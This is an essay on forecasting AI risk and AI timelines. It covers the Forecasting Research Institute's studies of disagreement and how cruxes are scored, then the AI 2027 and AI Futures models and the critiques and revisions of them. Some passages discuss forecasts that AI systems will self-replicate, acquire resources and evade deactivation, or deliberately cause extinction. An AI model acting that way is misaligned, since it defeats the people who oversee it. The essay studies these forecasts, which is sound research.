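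Kokotajlo argued that anyone who is 80% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for dangerous AI should be at least 40% sure that a million times more would be. Carlsmith objected at first, then realized he had misread the claim and accepted something close to it. This didn't change his forecast, because he was less than 80% sure that a trillion times more would be enough. He still put the chance of such AI by 2030 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50%. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for deciding what to do, while Carlsmith thought it might matter a good deal.

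## Studies of organized disagreement: do numbers find the cruxes?

Carlsmith and his reviewers found their cruxes by comparing tables and then writing to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find cruxes systematically. It brings together people who disagree about AI, collects their probabilities and measures which questions account for the gap between them.

### The 2022 tournament

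The institute began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

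Forecasters can't be rewarded in 2100 for being right about extinction. For such questions, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends testing how well top forecasters predict each other's judgments. This gives them a reason to take the question seriously, though it can also reward them for sharing a mistake.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

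By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their records give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but predicting the speed of AI progress more accurately doesn't mean they are right about its danger.

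### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study (Rosenberg et al.). The institute recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

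The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side would have.

The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing political response to AI, so even this small convergence was partly due to the news.

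People in other fields also tend to keep their views after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done so, and about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had new experimental results to react to, whereas people arguing about extinction had only each other's arguments.

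Working with explicit numbers did expose some inconsistencies. One skeptic answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises, got a result about a hundredth as large as their own estimate, and then halved that estimate. Another, who had put the risk at 1 in 100 million, realized they saw about a 50% chance of changing this figure within seven years, almost certainly upward. Anyone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten. They later raised it tenfold again, with what they admitted was "very little in the way of logic".

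The definition of catastrophe included a world economy below $1 trillion for a million years. A third skeptic worked out that this meant the death of at least 85% of humanity, and cut their estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. But all these corrections changed very small numbers and left the gap between the groups almost as wide as before.

### How to calculate what a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues score a question by how much its answer would change a person's estimate on average. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if this doesn't happen follows from the other three numbers:

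35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7% = 20%

The answer would therefore have a 35% chance of moving Alice's estimate by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving it by 4.3 points, for an average of 5.6 points. The published scores use logarithms, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, Alice would learn only about 2% as much from the answer as from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, but the question is still one of the better ones by the study's standards.

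A second score measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the disagreement between two people. The example below uses two participants from the study, given the aliases Blake (skeptical) and Yael (concerned). The question is whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

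| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two chances of a yes into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The average gap after the answer is then:

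22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7 points

So the gap shrinks by about one point. On the logarithmic scale it shrinks by 5.35%, which is where the study's headline figure of 5% comes from. The report also gives a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently by taking 5.35% of the original 22.7-point gap.

Blake would expect the two of them to converge, but Yael would not. Using Blake's 15% chance of a yes, the average gap falls to 20.9 points. Using Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because her current estimate is already the average of where she expects to end up. In general, if two people agree on how likely an event is, neither can expect its outcome to narrow the gap between them in percentage points, so a question is a good crux only if they make different predictions about it. This helps explain why near-term cruxes are so hard to find, since the tournament had shown that experts and superforecasters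 often agree about the near term.

### Questions that mattered less than expected

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. The METR question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, more than any other question. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if the answer were yes, but gave that only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence therefore came from the concerned group, whose median would fall from 25% to about 23% if the answer were still no in 2030. A few concerned participants would feel safer if the answer were yes, because it would show that the testers were doing their job.

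Some popular topics scored zero. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if they learned that US economic growth had averaged 4% a year until 2030, or that the government had required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

The participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' estimates did not overlap. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. This is the study's best evidence that asking for numbers helps locate disagreement, because people could debate whether explosive growth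 will happen without noticing that they disagree about what it would mean.

Other results are less useful. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusts would change their minds: superforecasters for the skeptics, and five named alignment researchers for the concerned group. If three of those five researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%. The median skeptic would not update at all, so the question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%. These results help by showing whom each side trusts, but they don't show what would persuade those people.

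The conditional forecasts were also unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When the concerned group spent about an hour on the question, their median was 17%, below their unconditional estimate. With only 11 people in each group, chance could also explain much of the ranking of questions. The 5% figure is therefore rough, though nothing in the study suggests that the true figure is near 50%.

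### Better questions from interviews

Perhaps the participants hadn't thought of the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more careful way of generating them. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about events that would considerably change their minds about AI risk. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, so that the probability of each one depends on what happened before it. The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then scored by estimating the risk of extinction by AI conditional on the answers.

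According to the institute's summary, the average question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The four most informative new questions are now on Metaculus, a forecasting site, where anyone can estimate how each question's answer would affect the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

The result is good evidence that popular questions are a poor guide to what matters. But the amount of information may still be small, since it is nine times a very small amount. The scores also came from superforecasters, so the questions that scored best may not be the ones that would change the views of the experts who proposed them. Rosenberg and colleagues had considered cruxes from these interviews when choosing their own questions, and still found nothing better than the METR question.

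### Where the disagreement lay

The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups differed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

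Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, consisting of extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. The median answers were:

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

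At the end of the study, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Its estimate for the broader set of outcomes before 2100 was less than five times as high, and over a thousand years the two groups' estimates were close. Some of this agreement is superficial, because the groups were worried about different things. The concerned group put 12% on an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, while the skeptics put 0.02%. The skeptics put 4% on people using AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, twice the concerned group's estimate.

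These numbers reflected different habits of thought. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. They said that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong. Concerned participants started from the history of more intelligent species driving others extinct, and said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

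This counts against the hope that a few near-term questions will settle the argument. It is weaker evidence against modeling, because participants linked each event separately to a catastrophe in 2100, without saying how the events affected one another. A belief such as "society adapts in time" influences every one of those answers, so asking about one event cannot isolate it. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* rates this study above similar projects for listing and measuring cruxes, but criticizes forecasters for seldom providing the model of the world behind their numbers. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of another person's model and seeing the result.

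A model could include the delay between AI outperforming people at most work and AI gaining power over them. The skeptics gave reasons to expect a long delay, such as slow progress in robotics, tasks that still need humans, and the possibility that society develops powerful AI but chooses not to deploy it widely. A modeler could represent each of these factors and look for evidence about it.

Distrust of theory is harder to handle. A skeptic who fills in a concerned person's model and gets 20% may decide such models are unreliable and keep an estimate of 0.1%. The modeler can add a weight for this doubt, as the MTAIR team did, but the two sides will disagree about the weight.

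The study also had no comparison group that argued without numbers. Participants described most of their differences in worldview in ordinary sentences, and careful readers can also find cruxes in prose. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, identifies cruxes in AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast by sorting the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the institute's study, the numbers were most useful for ruling out supposed cruxes, such as near-term economic growth or whether powerful AI will arrive this century.

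In 2025 the institute began a larger project, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month about what they expect from AI and why. One wave, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, asked how AI will affect AI research. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the panel repeated a question for the first time, asking again how AI will affect society by 2040.

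Repeating questions lets researchers compare how people said they would react to events with how they do react. In 2023, the concerned participants had often expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because politicians had started taking notice.

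## Case reports: AI forecasting models that changed their authors' minds

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasters at a research group called the AI Futures Project, have kept an unusually full public record of how their models affected their opinions. Since 2025 they have published one model, replaced it and updated the replacement several times, usually giving their own forecasts next to the model's output. The models estimate when AI will automate AI research. That date matters in many catastrophe scenarios because rapid self-improvement would leave people less time to notice that something was wrong. The date alone doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, since someone could expect fully automated research next year and still think it will go well.

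### The 2025 scenario and the code behind it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how a company might automate its own research and reach superintelligence during 2027, which was their most likely year, though their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team kept the original year, partly because it "would be annoying to change". In June 2025 Lifland wrote that their model was a significant part of the reason for Kokotajlo's shift. Lifland's own forecast had moved earlier, then slightly later.

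The model extends a trend in AI's time horizon, which METR measures. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. In early 2025 it was about 15 minutes at 80% success. The forecasters estimated what horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", and Lifland chose ten years. They then put roughly 40% on a curve along which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all of them together take:

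4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. An AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches ten-year tasks (20,000 working hours) after about 37 months, and one that starts at 15 billionths of a second reaches them only eight months later, after 45 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the lower starting point would delay it by more than 13 years.

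A computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out this property in a long critique in June 2025. Titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, and they were nearly indistinguishable over the years with measurements. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. So the forecast depended heavily on a structural assumption that the data could not confirm or rule out.

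The forecasters' preferred version of the model was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but Titotal found that the simulation code never used it. The code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and one forecaster's most likely date fell outside the range the fitted curve gave. Lifland said the curve had informed their choices. Titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving the chosen dates out of their write-up, then found them in a table and apologized.

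The critique also showed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. The graph's caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The original version of the graph also omitted METR's two earliest data points. Lifland ran the simulation to check and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and promised to correct the write-up. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median, then added that it plausibly would.

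Titotal's critique of AI 2027 is some of the best evidence that explicit models let strangers find mistakes, because titotal could compare the written description of the model with what its code did. But close to a million people had visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and most of them would never read the code.

### A better model and a later date

The group released its replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Readers can adjust it on a website. The central quantity is effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The model has three stages:

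- **Automating coding.** The time horizon grows with effective compute until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. As AI takes over more coding, research speeds up, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain.
- **Automating research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do AI research without people.
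- **Self-improvement.** Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, while good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters.

With those parameters at their medians, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031. Compared with the old model's steady exponential version, the delay was a little over three years. The authors broke down the five-year change as follows:

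| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

They said that better modeling had changed their views more than new evidence had. Part of the change in the first row came from an assumption they had not noticed. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever, however hard new ideas became to find. Another part came from a bug in the program's estimate of the speedup between the present and the superhuman coder.

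The authors wrote the hidden assumption into the equations of a formal model and published the model without noticing it. They found the assumption only when they built a second model that treated the same process differently. Supporters of modeling could claim this as a success, because the authors did find the assumption and could say roughly how much it mattered.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two. When the new model produced a different result, he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later. He then added another year for caution, which put his median for full coding automation at about 2030. Lifland adjusted the model's estimate from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

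Some news articles about the new model made the change look more abrupt than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded that their medians had shifted gradually.

### The reversal in 2026

The forecasts then moved the other way. These are the two men's medians for full coding automation:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
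|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 2030 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements drove much of the April change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added three recent AI models and switched to a new version of METR's tests. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

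In August they added two more ways to estimate the date. One extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolated coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered uplift the best basis for a simple forecast:

Months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

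Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would require an uplift of 20. On those estimates, full automation would take 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and arrive in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would move the date to November 2027. With a five-month doubling time but a current uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date would be spring 2030.

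In the full model, Kokotajlo's parameters gave nearly the same date whether he used time horizons, uplift or revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement was weak evidence because all three methods fed into the same model of AI research and he had guessed the numbers for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors might have subconsciously chosen parameters to confirm their existing views. They tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

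The largest change came in November. METR had studied Anthropic and estimated that its AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

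New forecasts based on simple extrapolation mostly put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, one that can replace all of a company's human researchers, between July 2027 and mid-2028. Running the existing model and keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May moved the date later, because the remaining simulations implied slower growth.

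All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

Others doubt that METR's report supports so large a change. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed the findings, but later took back part of that endorsement in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026). One reason came from another researcher's model of AI progress. In that model, AI labor can explain nearly all the acceleration only if AI makes each Anthropic researcher about seven times faster. At that speedup, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up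 its best AI, which Tadepalli found implausible. OpenAI's researchers had said they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep the latest models instead of an older one, and under the same assumptions this implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster. The formal model was useful here because it converted a speedup that sounded reasonable into a staffing trade-off that people could recognize as strange.

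Tadepalli also argued that Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even without more help from AI. METR's findings concern AI research, so they don't show that an AI that excels at research will soon outperform experts in everything else.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the two companies' own work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

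### Whether the models misled their authors

The December model seems to have moved Kokotajlo's forecast in the wrong direction. He had intuitively expected events to run a year or two behind *AI 2027*, and because of the model he came to expect a longer delay. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of that scenario. The old model had a bug and left out diminishing returns, but its dates were closer to what they now believe.

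The corrections could have been correct and still made the forecast worse, because they may have removed errors that had offset pessimistic guesses elsewhere. It is also too soon to say which forecast was right, because nobody has built the superhuman researcher yet, and the 1.7-fold estimate could be too high.

The speedup had less than a 4% probability under the model. How much it should lower confidence in the model depends on how probable it was under the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kokotajlo had been 80% confident in the model and would have given the speedup a 20% chance if the model was wrong. Seeing the speedup would then cut his confidence to about 44%. The drop would be smaller if he also doubted METR's estimate.

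Forecasters who reasoned more directly from observed progress went through a similar reversal. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported an update toward faster progress after several models had exceeded expectations. Kokotajlo might therefore have changed his mind similarly without a model. The comparison is imperfect because the groups see the same evidence and Kokotajlo gives weight to Greenblatt's estimates.

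Underestimating AI progress was also common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress.

One of the authors' mistakes was about which evidence to expect. In December Kokotajlo wrote that the next year would probably bring little evidence on how fast AI would improve itself, and that disputes over how to model the process mattered more. But METR's report then became the biggest reason for the November forecast. He was right to worry about measuring time horizons, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

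The group ran into the same measurement problem when it checked its forecasts against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, and that by their own estimate, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. By November they considered the speedup ahead of schedule. Progress accelerated during those months, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can measure the speedup well.

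### How easily people could find the mistake

Two older models were explicit enough that other people could diagnose how their forecasts failed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient software. This "biological anchors" report gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

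Tom Davidson later extended the method to include AI's contribution to its own development. His parameters put human-level AI in 2040, but with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's explanation of what went wrong in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. They came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy. But they expected software to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at 30% and a little over six at 200%. Alexander traces Cotra's figure mainly to one paper that measured progress on a single image-recognition task.

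That is a strong argument for writing a model down. Years later, somebody could identify the main bad input, name its source and keep the parts that had worked. The *AI 2027* team had done something similar in December 2025, when they divided a five-year change among four causes. But in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the parameters and the structure of their model, and could not reach a strong conclusion about why its forecasts had been so far off. People can check the record of software efficiency separately, but research taste and the speedup from AI are harder to observe, so several different changes to the model could explain the same data.

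Cotra's more recent forecasts suggest that a simpler method wouldn't have solved the problem. In January 2026, Cotra extended METR's trend, added a little for possible acceleration, and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Because the forecast had so few parts, Cotra could see at once that it was too conservative.

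### What the authors' own reports can show

Lifland and Kokotajlo published dated forecasts, which are better evidence that they changed their minds than recollections would be. Their explanations of why they changed their minds are less reliable. Kokotajlo's beliefs helped determine the model's parameters, and he then used the model's output to revise those beliefs. Lifland admitted in June 2025 that he had probably tuned the first model somewhat to fit what he already thought, despite trying not to.

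A modeler can also mistake agreement between two models for confirmation. Lifland had forecast a superhuman coder for 2030, later than the first model's date of December 2028, because he suspected that the model contained unknown errors. In December 2025 he was glad he had done so, because the later date now looked more accurate. But no event had settled the question, and the main new support for the later date was his second model. By November 2026 he expected something more advanced than a superhuman coder to arrive in 2027.

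The reports are most convincing when the authors say the model changed their minds against their inclinations, as it did Kokotajlo's in December. They are less informative about the 2026 changes, which were mostly due to METR's measurements and the performance of new AI models. The forecasting model mainly converted that evidence into dates.

### The argument over a "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the first model as the "least bad" one available. They wanted to show readers where their dates came from and give other forecasters something to improve. They also thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgment than to leave it out for lack of data.

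Titotal accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise but objected to people "basing life decisions on them", which titotal had seen happen. Titotal thought a compelling story with impressive graphs had persuaded readers that the forecast was rigorous, when six quite different curves could arguably fit the same data, with arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never. Titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

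One commenter asked which less shoddy model people should base their life decisions on. Another pointed out that nobody can prepare for every possible future, so even a cautious planner has to rule some out. Both are fair replies to anyone who wants to do without forecasts, but neither justifies much confidence in a particular date. The second commenter thought the model was a reason to take 2027 seriously, but not to move a large share of charitable money toward preparing for it.

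A third commenter went further, arguing that if the modelers choose which curve to fit, choose parameters that feel right and get very different results from small changes, they "might as well draw the graph by hand". This underrates the benefit of a model others can check. titotal could look for bugs and discover that the model implied an infinite time horizon after 45 months, which wouldn't have been possible with a hand-drawn graph. But the commenter is right about how much weight the output deserves, and the authors could have made this clearer. Lifland agreed that a disclaimer about the many non-obvious parameter choices might have helped. He hesitated to add one because it might make people think the model was useless, and acknowledged that this could be motivated reasoning.

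Titotal worried about people who rearrange their lives because they expect superhuman AI very soon. Planning around a late date can do the same kind of harm. Someone who began a five-year AI safety degree in January 2026, relying on Lifland's median of 2032 for automated coding, would have learned within a year that Lifland now expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

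## Public models that readers can adjust

Few readers will check a forecast's code, as titotal did for *AI 2027*, but anyone can change the inputs of the AI Futures Project's newer *AI Futures Model* (2025) at aifuturesmodel.com and see a new forecast. The modelers invite people who disagree with their guesses to do this. The hope is that these people will identify the number they dispute, rather than just say they disagree, and find out how much it changes the forecast. This works only if their disagreement is about one of the model's inputs.

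### What the tools let people change

The AI Futures site shows five main sliders, which the team chose because they affect the forecast most, and keeps the other inputs in an advanced panel. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has built several similar tools. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a playground for Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could transform the economy. The simpler *Direct Approach Interactive Model* forecasts when somebody will train an AI that transforms the economy. *GATE* (2025) links investment in AI to automation and economic growth. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the critics of AI risk arguments, all worked on GATE, and Cowen and Jones gave feedback.

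Unlike these tools, the *Map of AI Futures* and MTAIR's model give a probability of catastrophe. The *Map*, one person's side project, is a flowchart of questions about AI, and users set the probability of each answer.

| Tool | What users can change | What stays fixed | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | 33 parameters; checkboxes turn some features off | The equations, and the shares of computing power for training, experiments and AI coders | Dates for automated coding, superhuman AI researchers and superintelligence |
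| Davidson's playground | The model's parameters | Three equations, for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research | How fast AI automates the economy |
| Direct Approach | Spending on training, price of computing, progress in algorithms, computing power required | How these four combine | The chance, for each year, that somebody trains a transformative AI |
| GATE | Parameters, policies and three add-ons, such as uncertainty among investors | A loop in which investment buys computing power, automation raises output, and output pays for more investment | Paths for investment, automation and growth |
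| Map of AI Futures | The probability at each branch | The questions and their order | Probabilities of good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes |

Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. It trusts the model more for broad patterns than for exact figures. With some settings, the program fails to solve the equations properly. Epoch advises users who get a strange result to change a setting slightly and see whether the result jumps. Users with unusual views are especially likely to need this check, because extreme settings may produce errors that they mistake for real findings.

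### One substitution worked through

In *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, part of the research behind *AI 2027*, Lifland put 45% on AI's time horizon growing faster than exponentially, 45% on exponential growth and 10% on slower growth. A blogger who tried the simulation code distrusted the fastest curve and set its probability to about zero. Lifland wrote in his reply to titotal that ruling out that curve made superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, but that their probability stayed above 10% if the rest of the model was right.

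The calculation is a weighted average. Suppose the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 is 55% with faster-than-exponential growth, 13% with exponential growth and zero with slower growth. These three figures are invented to give results close to the ones the forecasters reported:

- **Lifland's weights:** 0.45 × 55% + 0.45 × 13% + 0.10 × 0% = 31%
- **Fastest curve ruled out:** 0.90 × 13% + 0.10 × 0% = 12%

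This showed that the forecast depended partly, but not entirely, on the fastest curve. Lifland could not dismiss the curve's effect, but a critic who rejected only that curve still had to take 2027 seriously.

Changing the weight didn't settle whether growth would be faster than exponential, because it added no evidence. It also left some acceleration in the model, since even in the "exponential" case AI speeds up AI research and the time horizon eventually grows faster than exponentially. A critic who doubted that too would have had to change another part of the model.

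The blogger also missed much of what titotal found wrong with the model, including how strange the rejected curve was. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out moved one version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That is about as large as the effect of ruling out the fastest curve, and readers could not have discovered it by moving the sliders.

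The same substitution is easier on the newer website, but its effect depends on the other settings. When Kokotajlo switched his version to exponential growth, the projected date for full coding automation moved five years later, to 2034. A forum commenter who made the same change on the site got 2042, apparently because the site's default parameters were Lifland's at the time. When Kokotajlo combined exponential growth with a doubling time of four months, as in the recent trend, he got 2030.

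He wasn't sure he should have left his other parameters unchanged. As he understands it, an AI with a ten-year time horizon is better than a human coder on tasks much shorter than ten years and worse on much longer ones. By that definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Someone who insists on exponential growth must mean something else by "time horizon", and should also reconsider how long a horizon full automation requires.

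A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project blog expected exponential growth to continue, but thought that a horizon of one month at 80% success might be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's requirement for full coding automation was then three years, which is 36 times as long, or about 5.2 more doublings. At his doubling time of 5.5 months, these take about 28 months. In a simple extrapolation, the physicist's lower requirement would therefore cancel almost half of the five-year delay that comes from expecting exponential growth.

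### Disagreements that no slider covers

One user of the *Map of AI Futures* entered their own answers to its questions and got results very different from their own beliefs:

| Outcome | User's result from the map | User's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8.9% | 10% |
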